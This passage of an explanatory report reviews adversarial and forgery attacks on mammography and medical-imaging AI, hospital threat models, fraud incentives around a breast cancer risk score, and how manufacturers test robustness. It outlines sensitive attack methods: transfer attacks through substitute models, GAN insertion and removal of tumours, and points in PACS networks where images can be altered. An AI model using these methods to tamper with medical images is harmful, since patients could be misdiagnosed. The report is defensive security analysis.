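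The same arithmetic may explain why adversarial training helped so little here. It usually added no more than 5 points of accuracy under attack, compared with 35.7 in the study by Joel and colleagues. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.15, less than one grey level per pixel when spread over the image, and then tested against changes more than 30 times as large. Their own training method, which combines adversarial examples with changes of contrast, was more robust until the attack budget reached about 8.

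AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* reports another, milder white-box result, in which the attack lowers a standard mammography model's AUC from 0.692 to 0.588. That still removes about half of the model's advantage over chance.

### Attacking a model through a substitute

Outsiders rarely have the weights of a hospital's software, but a black-box attack doesn't require them. The attacker often builds a substitute model, creates adversarial examples that fool it, and relies on those examples to fool the real target too. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, tested black-box attacks on a model that compares two successive exams of the same woman, as radiologists do.

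The data covered 590 patients at the University of Pittsburgh, 293 with breast cancer and 297 without. Each had a current exam and a normal one from about a year earlier. The team used only the view from above of one breast per patient and shrank the images to 350 by 400 pixels. The target model received both exams and the difference between their features. The substitute model received only the current exam, and the attacker altered only that exam.

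The attack takes 15 small steps along the substitute's gradient, keeps the altered images, and chooses among those that fool the substitute. For a woman with cancer, it picks the image closest to her earlier, healthy exam, so that little seems to have changed. For a healthy woman, it picks the image furthest from her earlier exam. This exploits a pattern in the data, where the average distance between exams was 0.38 for healthy women and 0.52 for women with cancer.

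Each pixel value could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 20 grey levels in a 12-bit file. The table shows the target model's AUC under this attack and under ordinary projected gradient descent, with two substitute models.

| Attack on the target | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.685 |
| Projected gradient descent, similar substitute | 0.289 | 0.573 |
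| New attack, similar substitute | 0.205 | 0.548 |
| Projected gradient descent, different substitute | 0.461 | 0.596 |
| New attack, different substitute | 0.418 | 0.577 |

The model's AUC of 0.205 was well below the 0.5 expected from chance, so it could still tell the groups apart but tended to reverse them. Most of the drop came from transfer itself, since the ordinary attack already lowered the AUC to 0.289.

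Adversarial training helped considerably, but the model remained vulnerable. The attack reduced the retrained model's AUC from 0.685 to 0.548, where 0.5 is chance, so the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. The training also slightly reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

The attacker in this experiment knew more than the term "black-box" suggests. The similar substitute was a Swin Transformer, like the target, and both models used data from the same group of patients. When the substitute was a VGG network instead, the new attack was much weaker, with an AUC of 0.418 rather than 0.205. The attacker also needed the woman's earlier exam to choose the best version, and the attack used the correct diagnosis to decide which way to push each score. Someone who wants to change one patient's result can simply choose a direction, but the AUC measures the effect of pushing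 every patient's score the wrong way.

A conference version by Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) uses data from the same 590 patients and reaches the same conclusion about existing defences. It reports one of the few recent attacks on breast imaging models, although the experiment dates from 2024.

### Adding and removing tumours

Other experiments used mammograms with forged content. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, tested whether such images would mislead radiologists but did not test a diagnostic model.

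CycleGAN is a type of generative adversarial network that translates images from one group to another and back. One generator learns to make healthy mammograms look cancerous, and another learns the reverse. Applying both in turn should recover the original image, which discourages the generators from changing more than they need to. An attacker can train CycleGAN on separate sets of healthy and cancerous mammograms, without before-and-after images of the same breast.

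Becker and colleagues trained a model to add and remove tumours in mammograms, using 680 images from 334 patients in two public data sets. Early in training the model adjusted brightness and contrast, then it added or removed glandular tissue, and later it thickened the skin and placed masses. It tended to put new masses on top of existing structures. Images with added tumours generally looked more realistic than images with tumours removed.

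In the first reading test, three radiologists looked at 30 original and 30 altered images, each 256 by 256 pixels. They rated the likelihood of cancer and said whether each image was real. The researchers scored the cancer ratings against the diagnosis of the original image. One radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the altered images, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The other two did no worse on the altered images, but they had been less accurate than the first on the originals. Two of the three could not distinguish altered images from real ones better than chance, and the third did only slightly better.

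The second test used 72 images of 512 by 408 pixels. This time all three readers did worse on the altered images:

| Reader | Cancer detection, originals | Cancer detection, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The combined drop was statistically significant, though only the third reader's drop was significant on its own. But the readers could now recognise the forgeries, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97. Becker and colleagues attributed this to grid-like artefacts that are easier to see at higher resolution. The readers had also learned the results of the first test and roughly what artefacts to expect, which may also have helped. Clinical mammograms have many times more pixels than the images in either set, and in 2018 the researchers judged that the technology was not yet good enough to pose an imminent threat.

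#### The Pittsburgh forgeries

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, forged mammograms of 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, more than ten times the pixel count of Becker and colleagues' larger images. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained a VGG11-based diagnostic model and two generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it.

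On real test images the model's AUC was 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly classified 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 negative images. The researchers then forged a counterpart of each image and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Original image | Correct before forgery | Wrong after forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, then removed | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Negative, then cancer inserted | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
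| Total | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The often-quoted figure of 69.1% covers only images that the model had first classified correctly, and it counts as wrong any answer that did not match the woman's real diagnosis. Even a robust model should classify a convincing forgery by what it shows, so the figure measures the quality of the forgeries more than a weakness in the model. The model separated the forged cancers from the forged negatives with an AUC of 0.94, better than it separated the real ones.

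The difference between 95.5% and 65.5% is also partly due to the cut-off. The model missed about 40% of real cancers, so it already tended to classify images as negative, and removing a tumour made it more likely to do so. Classifying every test image as negative would have given an accuracy of 83.1%, slightly higher than the model's 82.9%.

The attacker had some advantages. The generators were trained on data from the same hospital as the diagnostic model, and the network that judged the forged images during training had nearly the same structure as that model. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues thought an attacker could train on outside images instead, since mammograms are widely available, but they did not test this.

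#### Could radiologists spot them?

Five breast radiologists then tried to identify the forgeries. Four were attending radiologists with 7 to 14 years of breast imaging experience, and the fifth was a fellow with less than one year. They read 436 images, half of them fake, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 pairs of real and forged images, each with a third picture showing the difference, and read another 440 images.

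| Reader (experience) | Fakes identified, before lesson | Real images identified, before lesson | Fakes identified, after lesson | Real images identified, after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

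The readers identified 29% to 71% of the fakes before the lesson. UPMC (2021), the medical centre's own announcement, presents this range as their accuracy in judging whether images were authentic, but their accuracy over all the images was 53% to 82%.

Reader 4 was clearly the best at telling fake images from real ones, identifying 71% of the fakes with few false alarms. Reader 5 identified 44% of the fakes but also rejected nearly 40% of the real images, so she was close to guessing. Reader 3 identified fewer fakes than Reader 5 but never rejected a real image. Neither range shows these differences, and experience does not explain them.

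The lesson was less useful than the results on the fakes alone suggest. Afterwards, Reader 2's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on the fake images but fell by 16 on the real ones. She had become more suspicious but no better at telling fake from real. Only Reader 3 improved substantially, and Reader 5 got worse.

The readers in the study knew they were judging authenticity, whereas a radiologist reading screening exams in a clinic is looking for cancer and has no particular reason to suspect a forgery. On the other hand, a radiologist can usually see earlier exams and the patient's history, either of which might reveal that something is wrong. The readers were not asked for a diagnosis, so the study does not show how many cancers they would have missed.

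### Newer models and commercial products

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack on a commercial mammography product, a model that scores future breast cancer risk, AI for tomosynthesis, or a mammography foundation model. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad collections of images and then adapt to many tasks.

*Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) describes models as "robust" if their predictions are accurate and consistent in ordinary use, rather than if they resist attacks. The paper introduced Mirai, a research model that predicts risk at several points in the future and can cope with missing information about a patient's risk factors.

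In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared how well 15 foundation models predicted breast density, the severity of findings and cancer status. They kept each model's weights fixed, trained a linear classifier on its output using three data sets, and tested it on 12 others. This measures robustness to natural differences between data sets, not to attacks. Two vision-language models built for mammography, Mammo-FM and MaMA, had the best average results. However, training on mammograms did not reliably help, and DINOv3, a general vision model, was competitive.

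Foundation models could make attacks easier in one respect. Zhou, Hao and colleagues' attack was much stronger when the substitute and the target used the same type of network. If several companies build products on a foundation model that anyone can download, an attacker already has most of the target's weights and has less to guess. This is an inference from one small experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it on mammograms.

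The lack of published attacks on products is weak evidence that the products are safe. Outside researchers rarely have a copy of the software, and a manufacturer that attacks its own model does not have to publish the result.

### How far the results carry over

The experiments differ too much for anyone to rank the models by robustness. The table puts their main features side by side.

| Study | Data and image size | Performance before attack | Attacker's position |
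|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz | 100 images, 256 × 256 | 70% accuracy | Knew the weights |
| Joel and colleagues | 1,696 lesion crops | 76.4% accuracy | Knew the weights |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues | 9,173 images, 1,024 × 1,024 | Shown only in a graph | Knew the weights |
| Zhou, Hao and colleagues | 590 patients, 350 × 400 | AUC 0.704 | Used a substitute model |
| Becker and colleagues | 680 training images, up to 512 × 408 | Radiologists' AUC 0.67 to 0.85 | Forged the content |
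| Zhou, Zuley and colleagues | 4,346 images, 1,728 × 1,408 | AUC 0.82 | Forged the content |

None of these studies used images at full clinical size. A typical exam image has about 86 times as many pixels as those in the successive-exam study. It is unclear whether full-size images would be easier or harder to attack. Higher resolution made attacks easier on Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' photographs, but it also gives a forger more detail to get right.

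The research models probably looked more fragile than good commercial models would because their accuracy was modest. When a model has low confidence in many cases, many of its answers are easy to flip, as Joel and colleagues' analysis of the most sensitive images suggests. A commercial detection product trained on hundreds of thousands of exams may be harder to fool, although high accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks.

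Some conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. White-box attacks damaged mammography models built on different networks and data, with changes ranging from a few grey levels to a few dozen. A commercial neural network without any defence is unlikely to be immune. Attacks can also transfer between mammography models, at least when the models are similar and are trained on images from similar patients. Adversarial training reduced the damage in every experiment that used it but never eliminated it. Even when looking for forgeries, some radiologists miss many of those made by generators that are now at least five years old.

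The evidence does not support estimating a failure rate for any product. It also does not show that mammograms are inherently easier to attack than other images, or that high resolution protects them.

Success means something different for an attack on a risk score. The studies count answers that cross a cut-off in the middle of the scale or measure how the ranking changes, while a risk score matters near thresholds of 1.7% and 3.0%. Moving a diagnostic score from 75% to 50% takes a shift of 1.10 in the log-odds, and moving a five-year risk from 1.0% to 3.0% takes almost the same shift, 1.12. An attack strong enough to make a fairly confident diagnostic model undecided could therefore move a woman's risk score from well below both thresholds to the upper one, if the risk model responded to the same degree. Only a test on the specific model, whether Allix5 or another, can show how strongly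 it responds.

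## Who could alter a mammogram and what harm would follow

Laboratory attacks begin with the altered image already in the model's input. In a hospital, someone needs a way to put it there and a reason to try. Security researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. The experiments by Bortsova and colleagues assume an attacker who wants any wrong answer and can make subtle changes to the images. This attacker cannot alter the model, does not have its weights, and cannot submit trial images to see how it responds. A clinic that uses the software every day could submit trial images, so results for one kind of attacker don't cover all the relevant ones.

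### Where an image could be changed

A mammogram passes through several computers before an AI scores it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped the usual layout of hospital imaging networks from technical literature, commercial products and their own surveys of hospitals. They separate data at rest, such as files in the PACS or on a radiologist's computer, from data in motion, such as files crossing the network. An attacker who controls the PACS, or the link between the scanners and the PACS, can reach every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's workstation can reach only some of them.

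AI software adds more places where the image or the result could be altered, including the server or cloud service that runs the model and the message that returns its result. Where the change is made determines who sees it.

| Point of change | Image the radiologist sees | Image the software analyses |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray workstation, or its link to the PACS | Altered | Altered |
| Stored file in the PACS | Altered, if the change comes before the reading | Altered, if the change comes before the analysis |
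| Copy on its way to the AI software | Original | Altered |
| Result message | Original | Original, but the clinic receives a false score |

If an attacker changes only the copy sent to the software, ordinarily no one looks at the altered version, so the change needn't be subtle. The attacker could even substitute a different image. Tests that let each pixel change by only a few grey levels would then understate what the attacker can do. But the PACS still holds the original, so running the software again on that image would expose the false score. An attacker who can rewrite the result message doesn't need an adversarial example.

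Many imaging systems have been easy to find over the internet. Mirsky and colleagues ran a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,849 exposed DICOM servers and 842 exposed PACS servers. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could open those images without hacking tools. A researcher at the security company McAfee had already shown that some web portals allowed files to be changed as well as read, though read access does not always include this.

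### A test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested one point in this chain at a hospital, with its full permission. They connected a small device between a CT scanner and the PACS network, scanned a medical dummy, and intercepted the scan. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to an internal web viewer and once to the PACS over a connection that used an encryption protocol but still left the images readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

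The team reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its PACS supplier. It also learned that hospitals commonly leave this internal traffic unencrypted. Some old scanners and databases can't handle encryption, and some people wrongly assume that a PACS with no direct internet connection doesn't need it. The test covered one hospital and one CT scanner, and practice may have improved since 2019. Mammography units use the same file format and kind of archive, so they could well have similar weaknesses.

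An attacker with such access could use CT-GAN, a program from the same study that adds or removes lung nodules, the small round growths that may be cancer. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, and uses a generator to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills the gap with a large nodule, and another on benign nodules under 3 mm, so it leaves almost nothing to see. The program then adds noise to hide any smoothness and pastes the cube back. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card with publicly available scans.

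Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had nodules added and judged 94% of the patients whose scans had cancers removed to be healthy. Even after the researchers told them about the attack, they misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading lung-screening model got every altered scan wrong.

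These scans were content forgeries, so the study is better evidence about access and human readers than about adversarial examples. It is also more worrying than the Pittsburgh mammography study, in which radiologists looking for forgeries caught some of them. The CT readers could check a three-dimensional scan for inconsistencies and still missed most of the forgeries.

### What different attackers would know

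The people who might alter a mammogram differ in what they can reach and in how much they know about the model.

| Possible attacker | Likely aim | Access to images | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital employee | Money, revenge or harm to one patient | Often comes with the job | May see scores, but not the weights |
| Outside criminal | Ransom or a paid attack | Has to break in | Very little, so needs a substitute model |
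| Fraudulent clinic | Payment for more tests or treatment | Makes the images itself | Sees a score for each image it submits |
| AI vendor, or an employee of one | Better study results, or sabotage | Holds test images and perhaps customers' images | Has the weights |

A vendor could make an adversarial example more easily than anyone else, but it has the least need for one because it can change the software itself. Insiders deserve more attention than they get in most research on adversarial examples. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on the health care industry to internal threats.

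An outsider without the model's weights usually has to rely on transfer. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the substitute resembling the target. They tested retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides, but no mammograms. For each type of image, they split the development data into two halves with no patients in common and trained the target on one half. They trained substitutes on the same half, the other half or only part of the other half, using either the target's network design or a different one.

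Each pixel could change by up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 41 grey levels in a 12-bit file. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over two attack methods and two network designs.

| Substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
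| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as much different data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who knew the target's design and had its training data could make the chest X-ray model useless. An attacker with neither lowered its AUC from 0.75 to 0.65, removing two-fifths of its advantage over chance. This is serious damage, but much less than in the white-box attacks. Because changes of this size are already visible in X-rays, Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without inside knowledge.

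Pre-training can remove much of this protection. Developers often adapt a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, to medical images. When both the target and the substitute were built this way and used the same medical data, the attack cut the chest X-ray AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 if they shared a design and to 0.50 if they did not. For retinal photographs, the AUC fell from 0.94 to zero with a shared design. Pre-training made the attack less effective against the lymph node models, which were also the ones whose accuracy it had not improved.

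This helps to explain the more alarming results in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). They attacked three pre-trained models using separately trained copies of the same design. Accuracy at recognising a collapsed lung on chest X-rays fell from 94.9% to 15.1%, and accuracy on retinal photographs fell from 91% to almost zero. An attacker with such a close copy has a large advantage that most outsiders would not have.

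Allix5 would probably be difficult for an outsider to attack, because they would have to guess the network's design. Their mammograms would also usually come from different hospitals and machines than Clairity's training exams. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, both halves of the data came from the same collections, so transfer to Allix5 might be even weaker. If Allix5 was built from a public pre-trained network, however, the attacker would regain some of the lost advantage.

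Someone who can run images through the software and read the scores can also learn, through repeated trials, which changes raise the score. A clinic with a licence could do this without breaking into anything.

### The argument from financial incentives

The best-known case for taking these attacks seriously in medicine starts from money. Finlayson and colleagues made it in 2018, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues developed it in *Science* in March 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

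1. Health care involves enormous sums, and some people already cheat to get them.
2. Insurers and regulators will increasingly use algorithms to decide what to pay for or approve.
3. The people who gain from such a decision often supply the image behind it.
4. Models that read medical images are easy to fool.
5. Routine checks will stop cruder tricks, such as submitting another patient's image.
6. Some of these people will therefore turn to adversarial examples.

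There is strong evidence that medical fraud already occurs. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They also describe a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. Another common practice is upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than it performed.

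A doctor might also manipulate an algorithm out of concern for a patient rather than greed. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 article, a doctor who is certain that her patient needs a strong painkiller adds particular phrases to the medical record so that the insurer's algorithm will approve it. A doctor who wants an MRI scan for a worried patient might similarly be tempted to raise a risk score that falls just below a threshold.

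The prediction that algorithms will decide payments has come only partly true for mammography. Risk scores now appear in screening guidelines, but a clinician still decides how to act on a score before anything is billed. According to DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*, insurers may or may not pay for an MRI scan when a report says to "consider" one, but they typically pay when the report recommends it. The wording of a report may therefore affect the clinic's income more than the score does. Still, a clinic that sells MRI scans gains from high scores, and an insurer that pays for them gains from low ones, so both have an incentive to change the scores.

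The argument is strongest when the attacker is the one who supplies the image. A clinic makes its own mammograms, so it can alter them without breaking into anyone's network. Drug companies are in a similar position when they submit scans from a trial to show that tumours have shrunk. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model finds a certain degree of disease. The insurer could add adversarial noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations it has to cover.

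The evidence that medical models are easy to fool is more mixed. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical images are taken from standard positions and at standard exposures, so an attack doesn't have to survive changes of lighting or angle, as an attack on a self-driving car would. They also point to the small number of network designs in use and to slow software updates. For example, most US hospitals were using a 1978 edition of the standard list of diagnosis codes as recently as 2013. But the attacks Finlayson and colleagues tested used close copies of the target model, which Bortsova and colleagues' results show is a large advantage.

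Cruder tricks are risky for a fraudster because X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or check whether anyone has submitted it before. A radiologist reading a mammogram also usually has last year's exam for comparison. An adversarial change would pass such checks because it leaves the patient's anatomy intact. A fraudster could also choose borderline cases, on which experts disagree, so that no reviewer could confidently call the model's answer wrong.

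Some manipulation doesn't require a false image. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating a photograph of a mole to a particular angle can fool a classifier, and a dermatologist is free to hold the camera at any angle. A mammography clinic could repeat a view and submit whichever version gave the higher score. In Clairity's own test, swapping one valid view for another apparently changed the score by an average of 0.4 percentage points, enough to raise a woman's score from 1.4% to 1.8%. A digital signature on the file would not detect this, because nobody would have altered a pixel.

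### Easier ways to do the same damage

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* raises the main objection to this line of research. It questions whether an attacker with a particular goal would choose a small, carefully computed change over a method that requires no machine learning. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could calculate a pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over would be easier and would work in any light and from any angle. The paper does not discuss medical images.

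An intruder in a hospital's PACS could swap two patients' mammograms. One with access to the result message could change the score. A criminal could encrypt the whole archive and demand a ransom. None of these attacks requires a substitute model, and they would work whichever AI product the hospital had bought.

The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Allix5 has an AUC of 0.70, so it makes many. A dishonest clinic could act on every falsely high score and ignore the falsely low ones.

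Defenders of the research can reply that simple tampering is easier to notice. The paper acknowledges that a less visible change may give an attacker better deniability or more time before anyone detects it. A ransom demand reveals a ransomware attack. A swapped mammogram may not match the woman's earlier exams, and an edited score won't match the result of rerunning the software on the stored image. But if someone has altered the stored image, the software will return the same false score every time, and the error will look like an ordinary fault in the model.

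Mirsky and colleagues stress that malicious software could alter scans without a person directing it, which matters when a radiologist reads the scan soon after it arrives or the network has no outside connection. This is a weaker reply, because software could also change scores or swap files automatically, and those attacks would be simpler to program.

The same attack could work in many clinics, but the attacker would need access to the images at each one. Clinics using the same version of a product presumably run the same model, so a pattern of changes that works in one clinic should work in the others. With a universal perturbation, the attacker would not even have to calculate a new pattern for each woman. If all the images pass through one cloud service, controlling that service would provide access to them, but it would probably also allow the attacker to change the scores directly.

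Ransomware and image tampering can also be combined. Mirsky and colleagues describe a criminal who alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. A hospital could restore encrypted files from a backup, but here it would first have to work out which scans had been altered. A reliable, separate copy of every original would defeat the scheme.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different attacker in mind. The objection is mostly right about an outsider who must break into a hospital, because that access also opens up easier ways to do harm. It is much weaker for a clinic that sends images to someone else for a decision, such as an insurer or a clinical trial. The clinic can't edit the insurer's result or the trial's final analysis, and the image may be the only part of the process it controls.

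Allix5 does not normally work that way, because its score goes to the clinical systems used by the staff caring for the woman. A dishonest clinic could recommend the extra scan without fooling the software. The incentive to fool it would be stronger if insurers ran the software themselves, or required a score directly from the vendor, before agreeing to pay. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could change the input undetected. For a risk score, an insurer's payment rules could change both answers even if the software stayed the same.

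### The record of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues (2019) reported that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Bortsova and colleagues (2021) still described fraud using such attacks as a future possibility. Both papers are too old to show whether an attack had happened by December 2026.

The separate elements of an attack on a medical imaging model are all well documented. Hospitals have left image archives open to the internet, insiders have misused their access, and providers have submitted false claims. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which one in four US consumers had been affected by a breach of health care data. But the record up to 2021 contains no case in which someone combined these elements to deceive such a model.

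That absence is only weak evidence of safety. A successful attack leaves an image that looks normal and an answer that looks like an ordinary mistake, so a hospital would probably not detect the attack without comparing the file with a trusted original. Attackers also had less reason to try at the time, because few imaging models directly influenced payments.

### When the false result is a diagnosis

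Suppose an attacker uses small pixel changes to hide a cancer from detection software. A radiologist can still find the tumour in the image, so the harm depends on how much the radiologist relies on the software. If the software is a triage product, the exam may also wait longer to be read. If the changes instead make the software mark a harmless spot, the radiologist can look at the spot and dismiss it, but some women may still have an unnecessary recall or biopsy if the radiologist defers to the software.

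A forgery removes this safeguard because it also deceives the person reading the scan. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study would have sent patients with cancer home. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a forged tumour can harm a patient even if doctors never treat it, since the patient faces months of follow-up scans and uncertainty. In one of their scenarios, a politician withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis.

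### When the false result is a risk score

The FDA's order for Allix5 lists the harms of an inaccurate score. A falsely high score can lead to unnecessary imaging or preventive measures, and a falsely low one can mean a woman doesn't get imaging or preventive measures she should have had. The order also warns that patients may treat a low risk as no risk and miss their standard screening. The list does not mention tampering, but a score made wrong by an attack would have the same consequences for the woman as one made wrong by accident.

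The usual safeguard does not work for these errors, because a normal mammogram is equally consistent with a true risk of 1.2% or 1.9%. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much in an individual case either, since the great majority of women at both levels of risk stay healthy.

A doctor can also check the score against family history or an older risk calculator, and the order requires a warning to consider other clinical information. The woman's next mammogram will produce a new score, so an attack on a single exam might show up a year or two later as an unexplained jump, though an attack that continued from one exam to the next would not. The vendor must monitor how the device performs in real use, but this monitoring is more likely to reveal a shift across many patients than one woman's false result.

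The two kinds of device would probably attract different attackers. A risk that rises by less than one percentage point is unlikely to make a politician withdraw from an election, so forging a tumour would better suit an attacker who wants a dramatic effect. Small changes to a risk score would be more useful to someone who profits a little from each of many patients.

### Crossing the 1.7% threshold

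The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, publishes widely used treatment and screening guidelines. In spring 2026 it added AI analysis of mammograms as a way to identify women at increased risk of breast cancer, meaning a five-year risk of at least 1.7% (AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* gives Clairity's account of the change). CURE (2026), a magazine for cancer patients, reported the same figure in September.

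Under the guideline, crossing the threshold prompts a discussion between a woman and her doctor, not automatic further tests. For the Gail model, an older questionnaire-based risk calculator, the guideline's advice is to "consider" an MRI scan. DenseBreast-info criticises the threshold as too low, since most women over about 58 exceed it on the Gail model through age alone. The US Preventive Services Task Force defines high risk as 3%.

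Suppose an attacker wants to raise a woman's score from 1.2% to 1.9%. The size of the task is the difference in log-odds, shown here beside the same calculation for a diagnosis:

- From 1.2% to 1.9%, the log-odds rise from −4.41 to −3.94, a shift of 0.47.
- From 10% to 50%, as in a diagnostic model that goes from doubting a cancer to being undecided, they rise from −2.20 to 0, a shift of 2.20.

Changing the diagnosis takes a shift 4.7 times as large as changing the risk score. In the linear example with a million pixels, an attacker would have to change each pixel by about 2 grey levels to move the risk score and about 9 to move the diagnosis. A real network would give different numbers, and the two models might not be equally sensitive. Some diagnoses are also easy to flip. For example, raising a cancer probability from 45% to 50% takes a shift of only 0.20.

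The risk threshold is a particular concern because many women score close to it. In Clairity's study, the threshold falls in the fourth of the ten score groups, so roughly a third of the exams scored below it. Lowering every score by 0.55 on the log-odds scale would bring the seventh group's average down to 1.7% and move about another three in ten of all exams below the threshold. Raising every score by 0.63 would lift even the lowest group's average to the threshold.

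Making the women at greatest risk appear low-risk would be harder. The highest group averaged 9.05%, and lowering that to 1.7% takes a shift of 1.75, nearly as large as the one in the diagnostic example. A falsely low score would also harm these women most. For a woman near the threshold, a false score might cause or prevent a conversation about an MRI scan. That harm is much smaller, but an attacker could inflict it on far more people.

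Tampering with a single score would also be hard to prove. The move from 1.2% to 1.9% is 0.7 percentage points. In Clairity's test with simulated repeat exams, the median change was apparently 0.2 points and the average 0.8, so a few exams must have changed by much more than the typical amount. Those large changes may have come mostly from women with high scores, which would make a 0.7-point jump from 1.2% more unusual. A hospital would be more likely to notice an attack that always pushes scores in the same direction if it compared average scores between clinics or over time, because ordinary variation largely cancels out over hundreds of exams and the effect of such an attack does not.

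## How robustness is tested

To test for adversarial examples, a manufacturer has to attack its own device. One altered mammogram that moves the score is enough to show that the device is vulnerable, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose a poor one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defence's developer has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one way past it.

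No experiment can show directly that a device cannot be fooled. The next best evidence is that skilled people who knew exactly how the device worked tried hard to fool the released version and failed, and that separate checks showed their attacks were working properly. Much of the usual procedure comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide by researchers who had broken many published defences. The guide warns against following its checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could still satisfy every item.

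### Choosing the attacker and the budget

The tester starts with a threat model. For a risk-scoring device, it might describe a clinic employee who wants to raise a woman's score above 1.7%, can alter all four images before they reach the PACS, and can run the software as often as they like. Without a threat model, nobody can say what result would disprove the manufacturer's claim of robustness.

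Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences. A device that resists this attacker should also resist one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by using the system. A model's weights are a poor secret by that standard, because replacing them means retraining the model and validating it again.

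The budget, or limit on pixel changes, needs a clinical justification because it is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. A manufacturer could show radiologists original and attacked images at several budgets, in random order and without labels, and record their readings and whether they noticed anything odd. A defensible limit would be the largest budget at which readings change no more than they do when radiologists read the same image twice.

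*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) shows why it matters to check whether clinicians still read attacked images the same way. The attack used an image generator, so it had no simple limit on pixel changes. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images when the task was to recognise one condition, but for only 73.8% when it covered several diseases. Some of the other 26.2% may have been forgeries rather than adversarial examples.

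If the threat model includes an attacker who changes only the copy sent to the software, the test should also cover large changes, even replacing the image with a different woman's mammogram. For any attacker, the tester should try a range of budgets and state them in grey levels of the original file, to avoid the ambiguity in Joel and colleagues' budget.

### Attacking the whole device

Before the neural network receives an image, the product's software has to open the DICOM file, and it may crop the image, shrink it and adjust its brightness. An attacker usually controls the file, not the numbers that enter the network. The tester should therefore save each altered image as a valid file with whole-number pixel values and run it through the released software from start to finish.

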